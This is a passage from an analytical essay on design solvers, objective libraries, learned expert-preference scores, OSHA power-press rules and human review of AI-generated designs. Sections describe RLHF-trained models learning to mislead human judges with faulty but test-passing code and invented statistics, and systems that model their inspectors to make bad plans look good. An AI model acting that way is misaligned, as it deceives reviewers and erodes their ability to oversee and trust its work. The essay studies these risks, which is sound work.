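A simulator predicts what a design would do, and the library applies constraints or penalties to the prediction. For the press guard, it might calculate whether the panel can stop a piece of a broken die. A 0.2-kilogram fragment moving at 30 meters per second carries ½ × 0.2 × 30² = 90 joules, so the panel must absorb that much wherever the fragment strikes. Because a simulator represents how things happen, it can assess panel shapes that nobody has tried. But it covers only the events its builders included. If they left out metal fatigue, the library will accept a panel that cracks after a year of vibration.

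A learned score suits judgments that experts can make but not explain. The library's builders show experts two designs at a time, ask which they prefer, and fit a function that gives each design *i* a score *s*ᵢ. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an expert prefers design *i* to design *j* depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(*i* preferred to *j*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*ᵢ) + exp(*s*ⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))).

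Two designs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being the expert's choice. A 1-point lead raises a design's chance to 73%, and a 3-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scoring function to make the experts' choices as probable as possible. Because the function computes the score from a design's features, it can rate designs that no expert has seen.

### Learning what chemists prefer

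The drug company Novartis tried this method with its own staff. Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, collected more than 5,000 choices from 35 chemists over several months. They deliberately kept the question vague, asking which of two molecules the chemist would follow up in an early search for a drug.

First, the team checked whether chemists' judgments were consistent enough to learn from. In two trial rounds, 9 and then 14 chemists judged the same 200 pairs of molecules. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement between chemists was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. Their agreement with their own earlier answers was higher, at about 0.6. Some complained about "plague vs. cholera" pairs, in which both molecules had obvious faults, so the team filtered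 these out after the first round.

The model's ability to predict the chemists' choices rose from 0.6 with 1,000 pairs to above 0.74 with 5,000, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was still improving when the data ran out. The learned score correlated only weakly with the properties that chemists' software already computes. It also gave poor ratings to some molecules that had passed Novartis's written filters. Choung and colleagues found general faults in these molecules, such as an unattractive mix of flexibility and complexity, that they thought would be difficult to define as explicit rules.

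They then used the score to steer a molecule generator, and it behaved like any other proxy objective. They found it useful to stop optimizing when scores approached the limits of the range seen in training. Otherwise, the generator produced odd and sometimes invalid molecules, in regions where the model had no data on chemists' choices.

A hand-written score has a similar problem, which reuse can spread to other projects. The blog post *Getting Inside the Mind of the Medicinal Chemist with Machine Learning* (2023) explains that QED, the most widely used measure of drug-likeness, is a weighted combination of calculated properties and structural warnings, and that many molecule generators include it in their objectives. Choung and colleagues found that QED falls steeply as molecules get larger. It did poorly at separating approved drugs from a control set of smaller, computer-enumerated molecules,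 but did much better when the team left out the larger drugs.

The Novartis data also provide some evidence against relying on the translator. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025) tested leading language models of the time on 1,000 of the pairs. The best model answered almost twice as many general chemistry questions correctly as the best human chemist in the study. But when choosing between two molecules, the models often matched the chemists' preferences no better than chance. Today's models are much stronger and may do better, but the result shows that a model can know a great deal of chemistry without having picked up chemists' taste.

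### A score for flat bands

More recently, *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida et al., 2026) used expert choices to find out what a written score leaves out in a search for crystals with flat electronic bands. Electrons in a crystal can have only certain energies, which form bands. In a flat band, the energy hardly changes with the electron's momentum. When such a band lies near the Fermi level, roughly the highest energy that electrons fill, interactions between electrons matter more, and the material may be magnetic or superconducting. Physicists recognize flat bands by looking at a diagram and have no accepted formula for them.

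The team wrote a formula anyway. It covers only bands that stay within 0.2 electronvolts of the Fermi level along at least half of a standard path through the diagram, and measures how much their energy varies there. Ten experts then compared the same 200 pairs of diagrams. Excluding ties, the majority agreed with the formula 83% of the time.

The other 17% could have been carelessness, so Okabe and colleagues compared the experts with one another. If two experts depart from the formula independently, at rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, they should disagree at a rate of *e*₁(1 − *e*₂) + *e*₂(1 − *e*₁), which is 32% if each departs from it 20% of the time. The actual rate was lower than predicted for 44 of the 45 pairs of experts, so they tended to depart from the formula on the same comparisons. Difficult comparisons could cause some of this overlap by misleading everyone, but the team judged the gap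 too large for that explanation. They also estimated that about 5% of the training labels were mistakes, while 21% of the votes behind those labels contradicted the formula.

They next fitted a score to the experts' choices and used it to guide a crystal generator. A rater who did not know which structures were guided preferred the guided ones in 65% of comparisons, excluding ties. Of the 796 structures with the highest learned scores, 221 had no band that met the formula's criteria. The experts evidently also valued bands that are flat over a shorter stretch. KCo₂As₂, a known compound that the formula would exclude, has unusual magnetic behavior that other researchers had attributed to a flat band. Gaps in a library can therefore cause a solver to miss good designs as well as accept bad ones.

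The study shows that the generator came closer to the experts' taste, but not that it found better materials. Nobody has made the new crystals, and a band that is flat over a short stretch may have little physical effect. In a second test with a firmer standard, the team paired crystals that chemists had made with ones that exist only in computer databases, and fitted a score to tell them apart. On new compositions, the score identified the crystal that had been made 87% of the time, compared with 74% for the usual rule of choosing the one calculated to be more stable.

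Some developers prefer not to store chemists' judgment in a score. *GEMS* (2026) describes a molecule-design tool that gives chemists direct control over the optimizer at every step. They can apply judgments they would struggle to encode, but they will have to do so again on the next project.

### How the press rules grew

The power-press rules are a library that engineers and regulators have been revising for decades. They once banned operators from ever putting their hands between the dies. Oregon OSHA's *Program Directive A-291* (2013) explains why federal regulators dropped this "no hands in die" rule in 1974. The rule had not eliminated the hazards, extra backup guards had not improved safety much, and whether factories could comply was in doubt. The regulators decided to focus on making a single safeguard work well. In 1975, they added requirements for jobs in which operators reach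 in, including a monitor that blocks the next stroke when the brake has deteriorated too far.

A later change made the distance formula longer. OSHA's *Machine Guarding*, a page from the federal workplace safety agency, records a 1988 amendment that allows a light curtain to start the press as well as stop it. For presses that work this way, the eCFR gives the minimum distance as

D = 63 × (Tₛ + Tₚ + Tᵣ + 2Tₘ) + Dₚ.

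Tₛ is again the stopping time. Tₚ is the curtain's response time, Tᵣ is the response time of the controls between the curtain and the brake, and Tₘ allows for brake wear, which the formula counts twice. Dₚ is how far fingers can reach through the beams before the curtain detects them. If Tₛ is 0.25 seconds, Tₚ is 0.02, Tᵣ is 0.03 and Tₘ is 0.02, the distance is 21.4 inches plus Dₚ, while the short formula gives 15.75 inches. Each added term covers something that could let a hand reach the dies before the press stops.

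The rules also provide a way to learn from accidents. Within 30 days of an injury at the dies, the employer must report the injury, the task, the type of safeguard and the cause to OSHA's standards office or a state agency. "No safeguard in use" is one of the listed causes, but the employer doesn't have to explain why nobody was using one. If operators removed a guard because it was slow or awkward, regulators may not find out what was wrong with it.

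Even a table of numbers needs interpretation. The rules limit the size of the openings in a guard according to their distance from the dies, from a quarter of an inch at the nearest distances to 2⅛ inches at the farthest. When a safety consultant asked whether these figures referred to a single vertical measurement, OSHA (1998) confirmed that they did. It added that the figures assume hands of average size, so someone must check each installed guard before the job starts.

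Despite these difficulties, the press rules show the main advantages of a library. Anyone can read the figure of 63 inches per second, ask where it came from and argue for a different one. Comparing two editions shows what has changed. The same requirement applies to every factory, however well or badly the customer describes the job, and a correction benefits every later design. If a guard injures someone, investigators can check which rules it satisfied and look for the one that was missing. A translator's knowledge is much harder to examine, and the translator may ask one customer a question that it fails to ask the next.

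Learned scores have only some of these advantages. Their owners can store versions of them and apply them uniformly, but reading the weights of Novartis's score, a neural network, would not explain why it rejected a molecule. But written rules go out of date. The press rules in the eCFR still refer to the 1968 edition of a pressure vessel code.

### Writing the definitions in advance

Some AI safety proposals rely entirely on a written library. Donald Hobson proposes a theorem prover whose concepts people type in by hand. They would define a gradient in terms of limits, limits in terms of simpler ideas, and so on down to the axioms of set theory, but would supply no proofs. The model would learn by trying to prove or disprove random well-formed statements, so it would not need to read mathematicians' work. After adding definitions for computer programs, people could ask whether a program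 does what they want, or ask for short programs that solve a given problem and have properties that are easy to prove.

Such a prover would be about as close to human-blind as a useful solver could get. But Hobson does not expect it to work the first time. He suggests, for example, telling it to ignore theorems that are also true of trivial programs, or theorems so obvious that a copy a tenth of its size could prove them. He expects to add such conditions as the need arises, and they express part of what people mean by an interesting result. So even in pure mathematics, the definitions leave out some of the judgment, which people have to add later as rules.

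In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to use written specifications much more widely, including for drones, computer chips and machines that synthesize DNA. An AI system would have to supply a mathematical proof that its software meets a specification, and the hardware would not run any software without one. A proof can be very hard to find but takes little computation to check, and one checker they mention is only 300 lines of code. Even a hostile AI system could not prove a false statement, so people would not have to trust the solver.

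Tegmark and Omohundro's plan has four steps: discover the necessary knowledge, write the specification, generate the software, and prove that it complies. They want humans to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make sure it is complete. In 2023, they considered the last two steps the hard ones. AI has since become much better at both, so more of the difficulty now lies in the specification. Some requirements are easy to state, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. But they also want proof that biochemical designs are safe for humans, which would require someone to define formally what can harm a human body.

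A proof could establish that no finger-sized object can reach the dies while the press guard is in place. It would not show that the guard stays in place unless the specification also covered the reasons operators remove guards.

### A guard that blocks the view

Suppose the library's builders try to cover those reasons with a table of removal rates based on records from many workshops. In the table, operators remove a guard on 1% of cycles if it adds no delay, 2% if it adds half a second, and 30% if it adds four seconds. It is debatable whether this table counts as a human model, but it gives the right answer for the two original guards, since the solver now prefers B to A whoever places the order.

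The solver also keeps searching and finds guard C, a steel cover with a narrow slot for feeding in the metal. The cover has no door to open, so it adds no delay, and it stops 99% of injuries when in place. According to the table, operators will remove it on 1% of cycles, which gives 100 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 2 injuries per million cycles, well below guard B's total. But the operators can't see through the steel to check whether a part is sitting properly in the die, so they ruin a batch and start unbolting the cover. If it is off for 40% of cycles, the total rises to 40.6 injuries, which is worse than guard A.

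| | Guard A | Guard B | Guard C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time added per cycle | 4 s | 0.5 s | 0 s |
| Removal rate in the library | 30% | 2% | 1% |
| Predicted injuries per million cycles | 30.7 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| Actual removal rate | 30% | 2% | 40% |
| Actual injuries per million cycles | 30.7 | 6.9 | 40.6 |

The table is accurate for the guards in the records. Hardly any of those were solid steel, because the people who designed them knew that operators need to see the die. They never had to write this down, so the records contain no sign that it matters. A weak solver that made small changes to existing guards might never have found guard C, but a strong one will tend to find such designs, because it can sacrifice any requirement the library omits in order to improve the score.

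The real press rules in the eCFR require a guard to offer as much visibility of the dies as the other requirements allow, and to use fasteners that are hard for the operator to remove. A library based on these rules would probably have excluded guard C, which is a good argument for starting from a mature safety code. But a solver can't compute "maximum visibility" until someone turns it into a measurable requirement, such as that the operator can see at least 70% of the die from a normal working position. A strong solver will then look for the cheapest design that reaches 70%.

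### How a library can protect itself

One defense is to use conservative bounds. The longer distance formula does this by counting brake wear twice. The guard library could similarly set the assumed removal rate for any unfamiliar type of guard at 25% of cycles until someone has tested it. Guard C's predicted injuries would rise to 25.8, and the solver would go back to guard B. But the same assumption would count against a clear panel that added no delay and that operators were happy to leave on. Somebody would have to try the panel in a workshop before the solver could recommend it. That requirement seems reasonable for press guards, but it would be a serious drawback in drug discovery, where the purpose is to find something new.

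Another defense is to keep the solver near designs that people already understand. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a perspective on AI for drug design, recommends combining hard limits with a penalty for moving away from the original generator. If that generator produces design *x* with probability *p*₀(*x*), the standard form of the penalty leads to a new probability

*p*(*x*) ∝ *p*₀(*x*) × exp(*s*(*x*)/β),

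where *s* is the score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Okabe and colleagues guide their crystal generator in much the same way, by weighting candidates by the exponential of their score.

Suppose one in a million of the original generator's guards resembles guard C, and these guards score 5 points higher than the rest. If β is 1, their share grows by a factor of about 148, to roughly one in 7,000. If β is 0.25, the factor is nearly 500 million, and almost every guard the solver proposes will resemble guard C. The protection therefore depends on choosing β well, which is difficult without knowing how wrong the score might be. A strong penalty also removes much of the benefit of a powerful solver.

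The library's builders can also add a rule after each failure. Once they know about guard C, they add the 70% visibility requirement, and no later press will have that problem. The solver might then propose a clear plastic panel that meets the requirement when new but clouds over with oil within a month, so they add a rule about cleaning. In a mature field, such surprises should become rarer as long as new designs resemble old ones. A solver that explores very different designs may encounter problems that the existing rules don't cover.

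For this to work, someone has to notice each failure, preferably before it hurts anyone. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* recommends regular expert reviews to catch exploitation of the score early and turn it into new constraints, because experienced drug designers routinely spot problems that automated scoring leaves out, including molecules that would be hard to make or that the body would convert into something harmful. If so, a library needs reviewers to grow, and they must be able to recognize faults that none of its rules describe.

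## The case for human reviewers

A person who can reliably spot such faults may not need the library's rules. A safety engineer might reject a guard within seconds but struggle to explain why. This difficulty is a serious obstacle for a library and for a translator that has to state requirements. It matters much less for a reviewer, who can stop a bad design by rejecting it without explanation.

Leaving the knowledge with people also fits the reason for building a human-blind solver. The solver's objectives don't have to include operators' patience, and the translator can work with the general knowledge that any conversation requires. Because the reviewers' standards stay outside the system, their approval is better evidence about the design.

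### The independent-audit argument

Kumar and Garrabrant develop this last point in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They imagine developers who have built a very capable AI system and want it to design mass transit for a new city. The developers believe they have solved the safety problems but are not certain. They run the system in an isolated sandbox on data about a made-up city, then on more outlandish cities to see how it handles unfamiliar conditions. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. The developers must decide whether to give the system the real city's data and build what it proposes.

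Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether an impressive plan is a good one depends largely on what the system has learned. If the system knows about tunnels, trains and timetables but nothing about how people judge transit plans, it can impress inspectors only by using what it knows about transit, so an impressive plan is probably a good one. If it has an accurate model of its inspectors, part of its plan's appeal may come from choices that suit them and do nothing for passengers. Inspectors cannot easily distinguish this appeal from real merit, because the system has fitted its plan to the same judgment they would use to check it.

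The essay describes this using mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. When a system models people, its outputs share more information with the inspectors' judgment, so the inspection is less independent. A student who prepares from past exam papers creates the same difficulty for an examiner. A high score shows that the student can pass exams, but the higher it is, the weaker it is as evidence that the student knows the subject.

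The argument assumes that attractive bad designs are easier to produce than good ones. This is plausible for a transit system, which has to work for decades but can win approval after a few weeks of inspection. It is less plausible for a bracket, which a technician can test by loading it until it breaks.

### The argument in numbers

Some invented figures show how much independence can matter. Suppose a solver produces 1,000 designs, of which 100 are good, and reviewers pass 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They accept 90 good designs and 90 bad ones, so half the designs they accept are good.

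Now suppose a system that models the reviewers optimizes its designs for appearance, and 60% of the bad ones pass. The reviewers accept the same 90 good designs but 540 bad ones, and the probability falls to 90/630, or 14%. They are as careful as before, but their approval has lost most of its value. In general, if a fraction *g* of the designs is good, and reviewers pass a fraction *t* of the good ones and *f* of the bad ones,

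P(good | accepted) = *gt* / (*gt* + (1 − *g*)*f*).

A defender of human models could reply that a system that understands passengers will produce more good designs. If 60% of bad designs pass, the formula shows that an accepted design is good half the time only when 40% of all designs are good, which is four times the share in the example. Knowledge of passengers might raise the share that much for a transit system, but hardly for a turbine blade. The case for a human-blind solver with human reviewers is therefore stronger for products that have little to do with people, although reviewers' tacit knowledge of people is also least useful for those products.

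### What training for approval does to judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure how much the pass rate for bad work rises. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common training method that rewards a model for outputs people are likely to approve. The team applied it to two small language models, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs. In a pilot study, people judged programs mostly by writing two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests available.

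Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. The students accepted 29.6% of wrong programs before the models were trained and 47.9% afterward. The share of wrong answers that the freelancers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% under one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% under another, while the models barely improved at the tasks. After training, the faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote. If one program in ten were correct and the students accepted 90% of the correct ones, the probability that an accepted program is correct would fall from 25% before training to 17% after it.

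Wen and colleagues also trained versions of the models by rewarding correct work, and judges' acceptance of wrong work rose far less. This comparison comes closest to the human-blind case, because these models were not rewarded for whatever a hurried judge would accept.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the original paper's results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found bugs in the code that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims, though they describe their own counter-evidence as partial. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and ordinary approval training may not produce it. The judges in the original study also worked quickly and were not specialists, unlike the reviewers an engineering firm would want.

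### Rejection also selects

Removing human models from the solver does not fully solve the problem. When reviewers reject a design, the developers or the system revise it until a version passes. A bad version can pass if its flaws fall in a reviewer's blind spot. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimization because the selection takes place in the cycle of review and revision, outside the system.

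If the rounds are independent and a bad design has the same invented 10% chance of passing each one, its chance of passing at least once in ten rounds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Good designs almost always pass within ten rounds. Of the original 1,000 designs, reviewers would eventually accept all 100 good ones and about 586 bad ones.

| | Good designs accepted | Bad designs accepted | Accepted designs that are good |
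|---|---|---|---|
| Solver without a model of reviewers, one review | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| System optimized for appearance, one review | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| Solver without a model of reviewers, up to ten reviews | 100 | 586 | 15% |

Ten rounds of honest resubmission do about as much damage here as deliberate optimization for appearance. Real rounds are not independent, which could make the damage larger or smaller. A reviewer who remembers a fault will probably catch it again, but revisions tend to remove the faults that reviewers complained about and leave the ones they overlooked, so later versions may pass more easily. The calculation also assumes that a bad design stays bad, whereas a useful rejection leads to a real improvement.

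Kumar and Garrabrant still consider the outer loop the lesser danger, because its pressure is weaker. A system with an accurate model of its reviewers can test candidates against that model before anyone sees them. At a 10% pass rate, it would need only ten tries, on average, to find a bad design that would pass, and nobody would know about the other nine. Ten rounds with real people take weeks and leave a record of rejections that should make a manager suspicious. The manager can also limit the number of rounds. With a limit of three, the chance of a bad design passing would be 27%.

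The solver can also learn about the reviewers from their feedback. It learns little from a bare refusal and more from written comments, whether they concern the objectives, as in SAGA's co-pilot mode, or the solver's reasoning. If developers train the solver on a record of past decisions, even bare refusals will gradually give it a model of the reviewers, and the audit will stop being independent.

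### How many faults do reviewers find?

Some of the best evidence on how well experts judge finished work comes from scientific peer review. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of automated research, summarizes controlled trials in which experimenters inserted errors or weaknesses into manuscripts. Reviewers found between a quarter and a third of these flaws, and training helped little. Reviewers of the same manuscript agreed only weakly. The Novartis chemists also agreed only modestly about which molecules to follow up.

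A reviewer needs to find only one serious fault to reject a design, so the pass rate for bad designs depends on how many faults each one has as well as on these detection rates. A reviewer who finds each fault with probability 30% will miss all six faults in a poor design about 12% of the time, which is close to the 10% in the example. But the same reviewer will pass a design with a single serious fault 70% of the time. A strong solver with a good library will mostly make mistakes of this kind, because its designs will meet every written requirement but fail on a single unwritten one.

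More reviewers would help if they overlooked different things. If each reviewer independently had a 30% chance of finding the fault, nine would catch it 96% of the time and two would catch it 51% of the time. Engineers who trained together and work for the same firm probably share many blind spots. AI judges do too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a panel of nine models whose errors overlapped so much that it was worth about two independent votes. Adding one press operator to a panel of engineers may therefore help more than adding three more engineers.

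*To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 papers from two leading machine-learning conferences and a journal, all of which had passed expert review. More than half of the mistakes were in mathematics and formulas. Many may be trivial slips that a reviewer would reasonably ignore, so the figure is better evidence of how much escapes notice than of how many papers are wrong.

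AI reviewers might do better. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and together the systems found 93. These results compare well with the human trials, although the errors were different and Litvak did not count false alarms. Litvak had created all seven of the missed errors by deleting information from a paper.

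AI reviewers would also weaken the independence that makes human review attractive, because they are language models, like the translator, and may share its blind spots. They can be easy to fool. According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), AI reviewers accepted fabricated papers at rates of up to 82% in one set of adversarial tests, and in another study their scores shifted when papers were reworded without changing the content.

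A company may have fewer human reviewers than it thinks. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) notes that a detection firm flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, as entirely AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, but overloaded reviewers have an obvious reason to hand the work to a model.

### Too many designs to review

The workload is likely to grow. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combined usage data from Google's Gemini models with a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but as it made some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moved to experiments and validation. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages over the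 past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*).

Checking the AI's work also takes up some of the time saved. Among scientists who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time checking outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and three quarters. The survey's respondents came from online panels, so it may overrepresent heavy AI users. They were also checking work they had requested themselves, whereas a reviewer in an engineering firm may have to check the output of a solver that serves dozens of colleagues.

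People also check selectively. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request called for greater scientific expertise. This doesn't show that they relied on the AI too much, since they could check an answer without telling the chatbot, and not every answer needs checking. But if reviewers examine only the designs that look difficult, they will miss faults in those that look routine.

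Weiss (2026) warns in the conceptual paper *Human-AI Collaboration* that people who delegate work to AI may simply accept the results, and advises them to review at least a sample. Sampling can work for products that a firm designs in large numbers. Suppose a solver produces thousands of custom machine parts a year and 5% of them have a serious fault. A reviewer who recognized every fault would need a random sample of about 60 designs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A reviewer who recognized only 30% of faults would need about 200. At an hour each, reviewing 200 designs would take five weeks of work, which a large manufacturer could afford to pay for.

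Reviewing a sample of designs reveals that the process has a problem, but most of the faulty parts go into use before anyone corrects them. That may be acceptable for brackets, but it isn't for aircraft controls, where someone has to review every design. A random sample can also miss the rare designs that exploit a proxy objective the most, so reviewers should look at the highest-scoring designs as well.

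### Designs too strange for trained intuition

An expert's intuition comes from the designs they have seen, but a powerful solver is valuable partly because it finds designs nobody has seen. An expert reviewing such a design may reject a good one because it looks wrong or accept a bad one because its fault is unfamiliar.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two, drawing on a literature review and decades of experience, and Google's AI agent Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs blocked the fibrosis, while neither of Peltz's helped. Five drugs are far too few to compare experts with AI, and the account comes from the company that makes the agent. But if Peltz had tested only his own choices,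 he would have missed both drugs that worked.

Mathematicians can get around this problem because a computer can check a formal proof that no human can follow. Even in mathematics, Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expects "proof indigestion", as AI produces results faster than people can review them. But a program can't check whether a new kind of handle will confuse the person who picks it up, so its designers have to build one and watch people use it.

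Reviewers may eventually become scarce. They gained their tacit knowledge by designing things and dealing with the results, and the next generation will get much less of this practice if solvers do the designing. Google DeepMind raises the same worry about young scientists and suggests periods of training without AI agents. A firm that relies on reviewers would need similar training. It might, for example, have junior engineers design some products without solvers and spend time where people use them. This training would cost money every year, while a library costs little to keep once built.

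### Prototypes and trials

Reviewers can judge much better when they have results to look at. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested this with research ideas about language models. In an earlier study, experts had rated written ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them, and the AI's ideas scored higher. The team then randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on this and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing the ideas' sources.

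After execution, the average effectiveness score for human ideas slipped from 4.83 to 4.78 on a ten-point scale, while the score for AI ideas fell from 6.00 to 4.13. The AI ideas also fell significantly more than the human ideas on novelty, excitement and overall quality. They ended up below the human ideas on all four measures, although with only 43 projects those final differences could be due to chance.

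The study's AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have surpassed, so it doesn't show how good AI ideas are today. Its evidence about reviewers is less dated. Experts who read proposals gave higher scores to ideas that turned out no better in practice, and scores before execution only weakly predicted scores after it. When reviewers could see results, they considered more factors and noticed weaknesses that weren't apparent in the proposals.

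A prototype can also reveal harms that appear only in use, if someone measures the right thing. Suppose a factory tests guard C, the steel cover that blocks the operators' view, for 10,000 cycles. At 40.6 injuries per million cycles, the expected number of injuries is 0.4, so about two in three such trials would end without an injury. A reviewer who looked only at injuries would probably approve the guard. But the operators would run the press with the cover off for about 4,000 cycles, compared with 200 for guard B, and any visitor to the workshop would notice. The factory could add a light curtain to protect the operators during the trial.

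Some harms take too long to appear in any reasonable trial. A hinge may wear out after two years, and a drug may cause damage that appears decades later. The factory or the regulator has to keep watching for such harms after release, and reviewers must be able to withdraw approval, which is much easier for a press guard than for a bridge.

### Evidence without persuasion

The translator normally explains the finished design, and its explanation may influence reviewers more than the design does. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the trained model defended wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments that the judges found convincing. A firm can reduce this influence by having reviewers record a decision based on the drawings, the formal problem and the raw test results before they read any explanation. If they read the formal problem before the solver starts, they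 may prevent a bad design.

Reviewers who are not given explanations can still be given other information, such as records of how a design was made. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports a test of how well audits detected hidden flaws in the methods of AI-written research, using a balanced set of cases. Audits based on the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. With records of how the work was done, accuracy rose to 81.5%. For a machine part, the equivalent records would include failed simulations, rejected versions and every change to the objectives. Reading them takes time, which makes the shortage of reviewers worse, and some designs are hard to understand without an explanation. In those cases, reviewers could question a separate explainer model instead of the translator.

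### The press guard with a reviewer

For the press, the solver first returns guard A, and the safety engineer rejects it. The system receives only her refusal, so the next design, guard C, avoids guard A's delay but has a different fault. If she has set up a press herself, she will look for the die and realize she can't see it. If she hasn't, she may approve the guard, and a trial will have to reveal the mistake. If she catches it and then accepts the solver's next design, guard B, the factory gets the right guard without anyone estimating how long operators will wait or writing down how much of the die they need to see. But she has had to review three designs for one press, with a chance of passing a bad one each time. Her reasons are still only in her head, so the next order will start with guard A again, and once she retires, someone else may approve it.

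## How much design judgment can be written down

The safety engineer rejected guard A and then guard C without giving her reasons, but she might have been able to write them down. A reason is verifiable if a program can check it, such as a minimum share of the die that the operator must be able to see, and it can then go into the objective library. Other reasons are articulable but not verifiable, such as "The operator must be able to tell whether the part is sitting properly." A language model could work out what this requires of a particular press, but a solver cannot compute it. If she can't put a reason into words, the system has to learn it from examples of her decisions, or she has to keep reviewing designs.

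A library is enough if nearly all design judgment is verifiable. If most of the rest can be put into words, a translator can hold it. Engineers have been trying to turn experts' judgment into rules for almost fifty years, and their records show how much of it can be written down.

### Expert systems and the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and draws conclusions from them by logic. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), such systems dominated AI in the 1980s but were limited by the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Experts often could not state the knowledge behind their judgments. Even when they could, converting it into formal rules took them and the programmers a long time.

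Bennett and Engelmore's *Experience Using EMYCIN* reports how long it took to write rules for SACON, a late-1970s system that advised engineers on how to set up a program that simulates stress in structures such as aircraft wings. Learning all of the simulation program's options took about a year of experience. Under one SACON rule, fatigue is a concern if the part is metal, the tolerable error is between 5% and 30%, the stress exceeds 0.9 on a relative scale, and the load repeats between 1,000 and 10,000 times. Each of the first 170 rules took about four hours to formulate and implement, or about 680 hours in all.

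Yet the expert had little trouble expressing his knowledge as rules. The interviewer helped by sometimes playing the part of the program, asking for a rule whenever one was needed to reach a conclusion. Bennett and Engelmore warn that without some structure to guide the work, experts typically produce "a confused and unusable web of facts".

R1, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation began using in 1980, was closer to a solver with an objective library. Given a customer's order, it added any missing components and worked out how to arrange the full set, typically about 90 components. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott says his first version had about 250 rules, drawn from two manuals and from an engineer who had already analyzed the task. It could configure simple orders, but he guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed.

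Experts then examined R1's output and pointed out mistakes. Each discussion produced a rule to correct the mistake and usually several related ones the expert suggested. Five months later, R1 had about 750 rules, so the special cases had required twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Six experts checked its work on 50 new orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. By 1986, it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, according to the university course page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, although it also needed expensive rewriting.

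R1 is good evidence for libraries, at least when the task concerns hardware and not people. It also supports the case for reviewers, because most of its rules came from experts looking at faulty results. If McDermott had relied only on interviews in advance, he might have collected far fewer than 750 rules.

### Two interviews at Siemens

*BC Protocol* (2026) attributes part of the bottleneck to the if-then format, because an expert's judgment loses something when a programmer breaks it into separate rules. Language models can learn from reasoning in ordinary language, which is how experts explain themselves.

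Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs with Codified Human Expert*, combined both formats at the engineering company Siemens. One Siemens program searches for good designs by running many simulations, and engineers need experience to choose charts that help them understand the results. The team interviewed two specialists, one in the software and one in data visualization, for 60 to 90 minutes each, asking them to talk through their usual process and respond to example tasks.

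The software specialist gave firm rules, such as first checking whether the search has converged, meaning that its results have settled. The team wrote these rules as Python functions. The visualization specialist gave principles for readable charts, such as showing no more than two quantities in a plot of the search's history and using dashed lines for those that haven't converged. The team put these in the language model's instructions. In early tests, neither the functions nor the instructions were enough on their own.

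Twelve evaluators compared the resulting agent with a language model that had only technical manuals and code examples. Across five tasks, they scored the agent's charts 2.60 out of 3 on average and the other model's charts 0.85. In two tasks, the model without the rules put 14 quantities on one chart, with a scale so large that the chart was unreadable.

This is a large improvement for two short interviews. Ulan uulu and colleagues call the chart principles tacit, but the specialist stated them when asked, so in Collins's terms they were relational. The agent still lacked some of the experts' judgment. Its chart of the trade-off between weight and stiffness was less insightful than an expert's, and another chart did not highlight an unusual design that the expert had highlighted. The case also covers only charts at one company, where the first author works, and charts are easier to correct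 than machines. Still, it suggests that firm rules should go into the library and looser principles into the translator.

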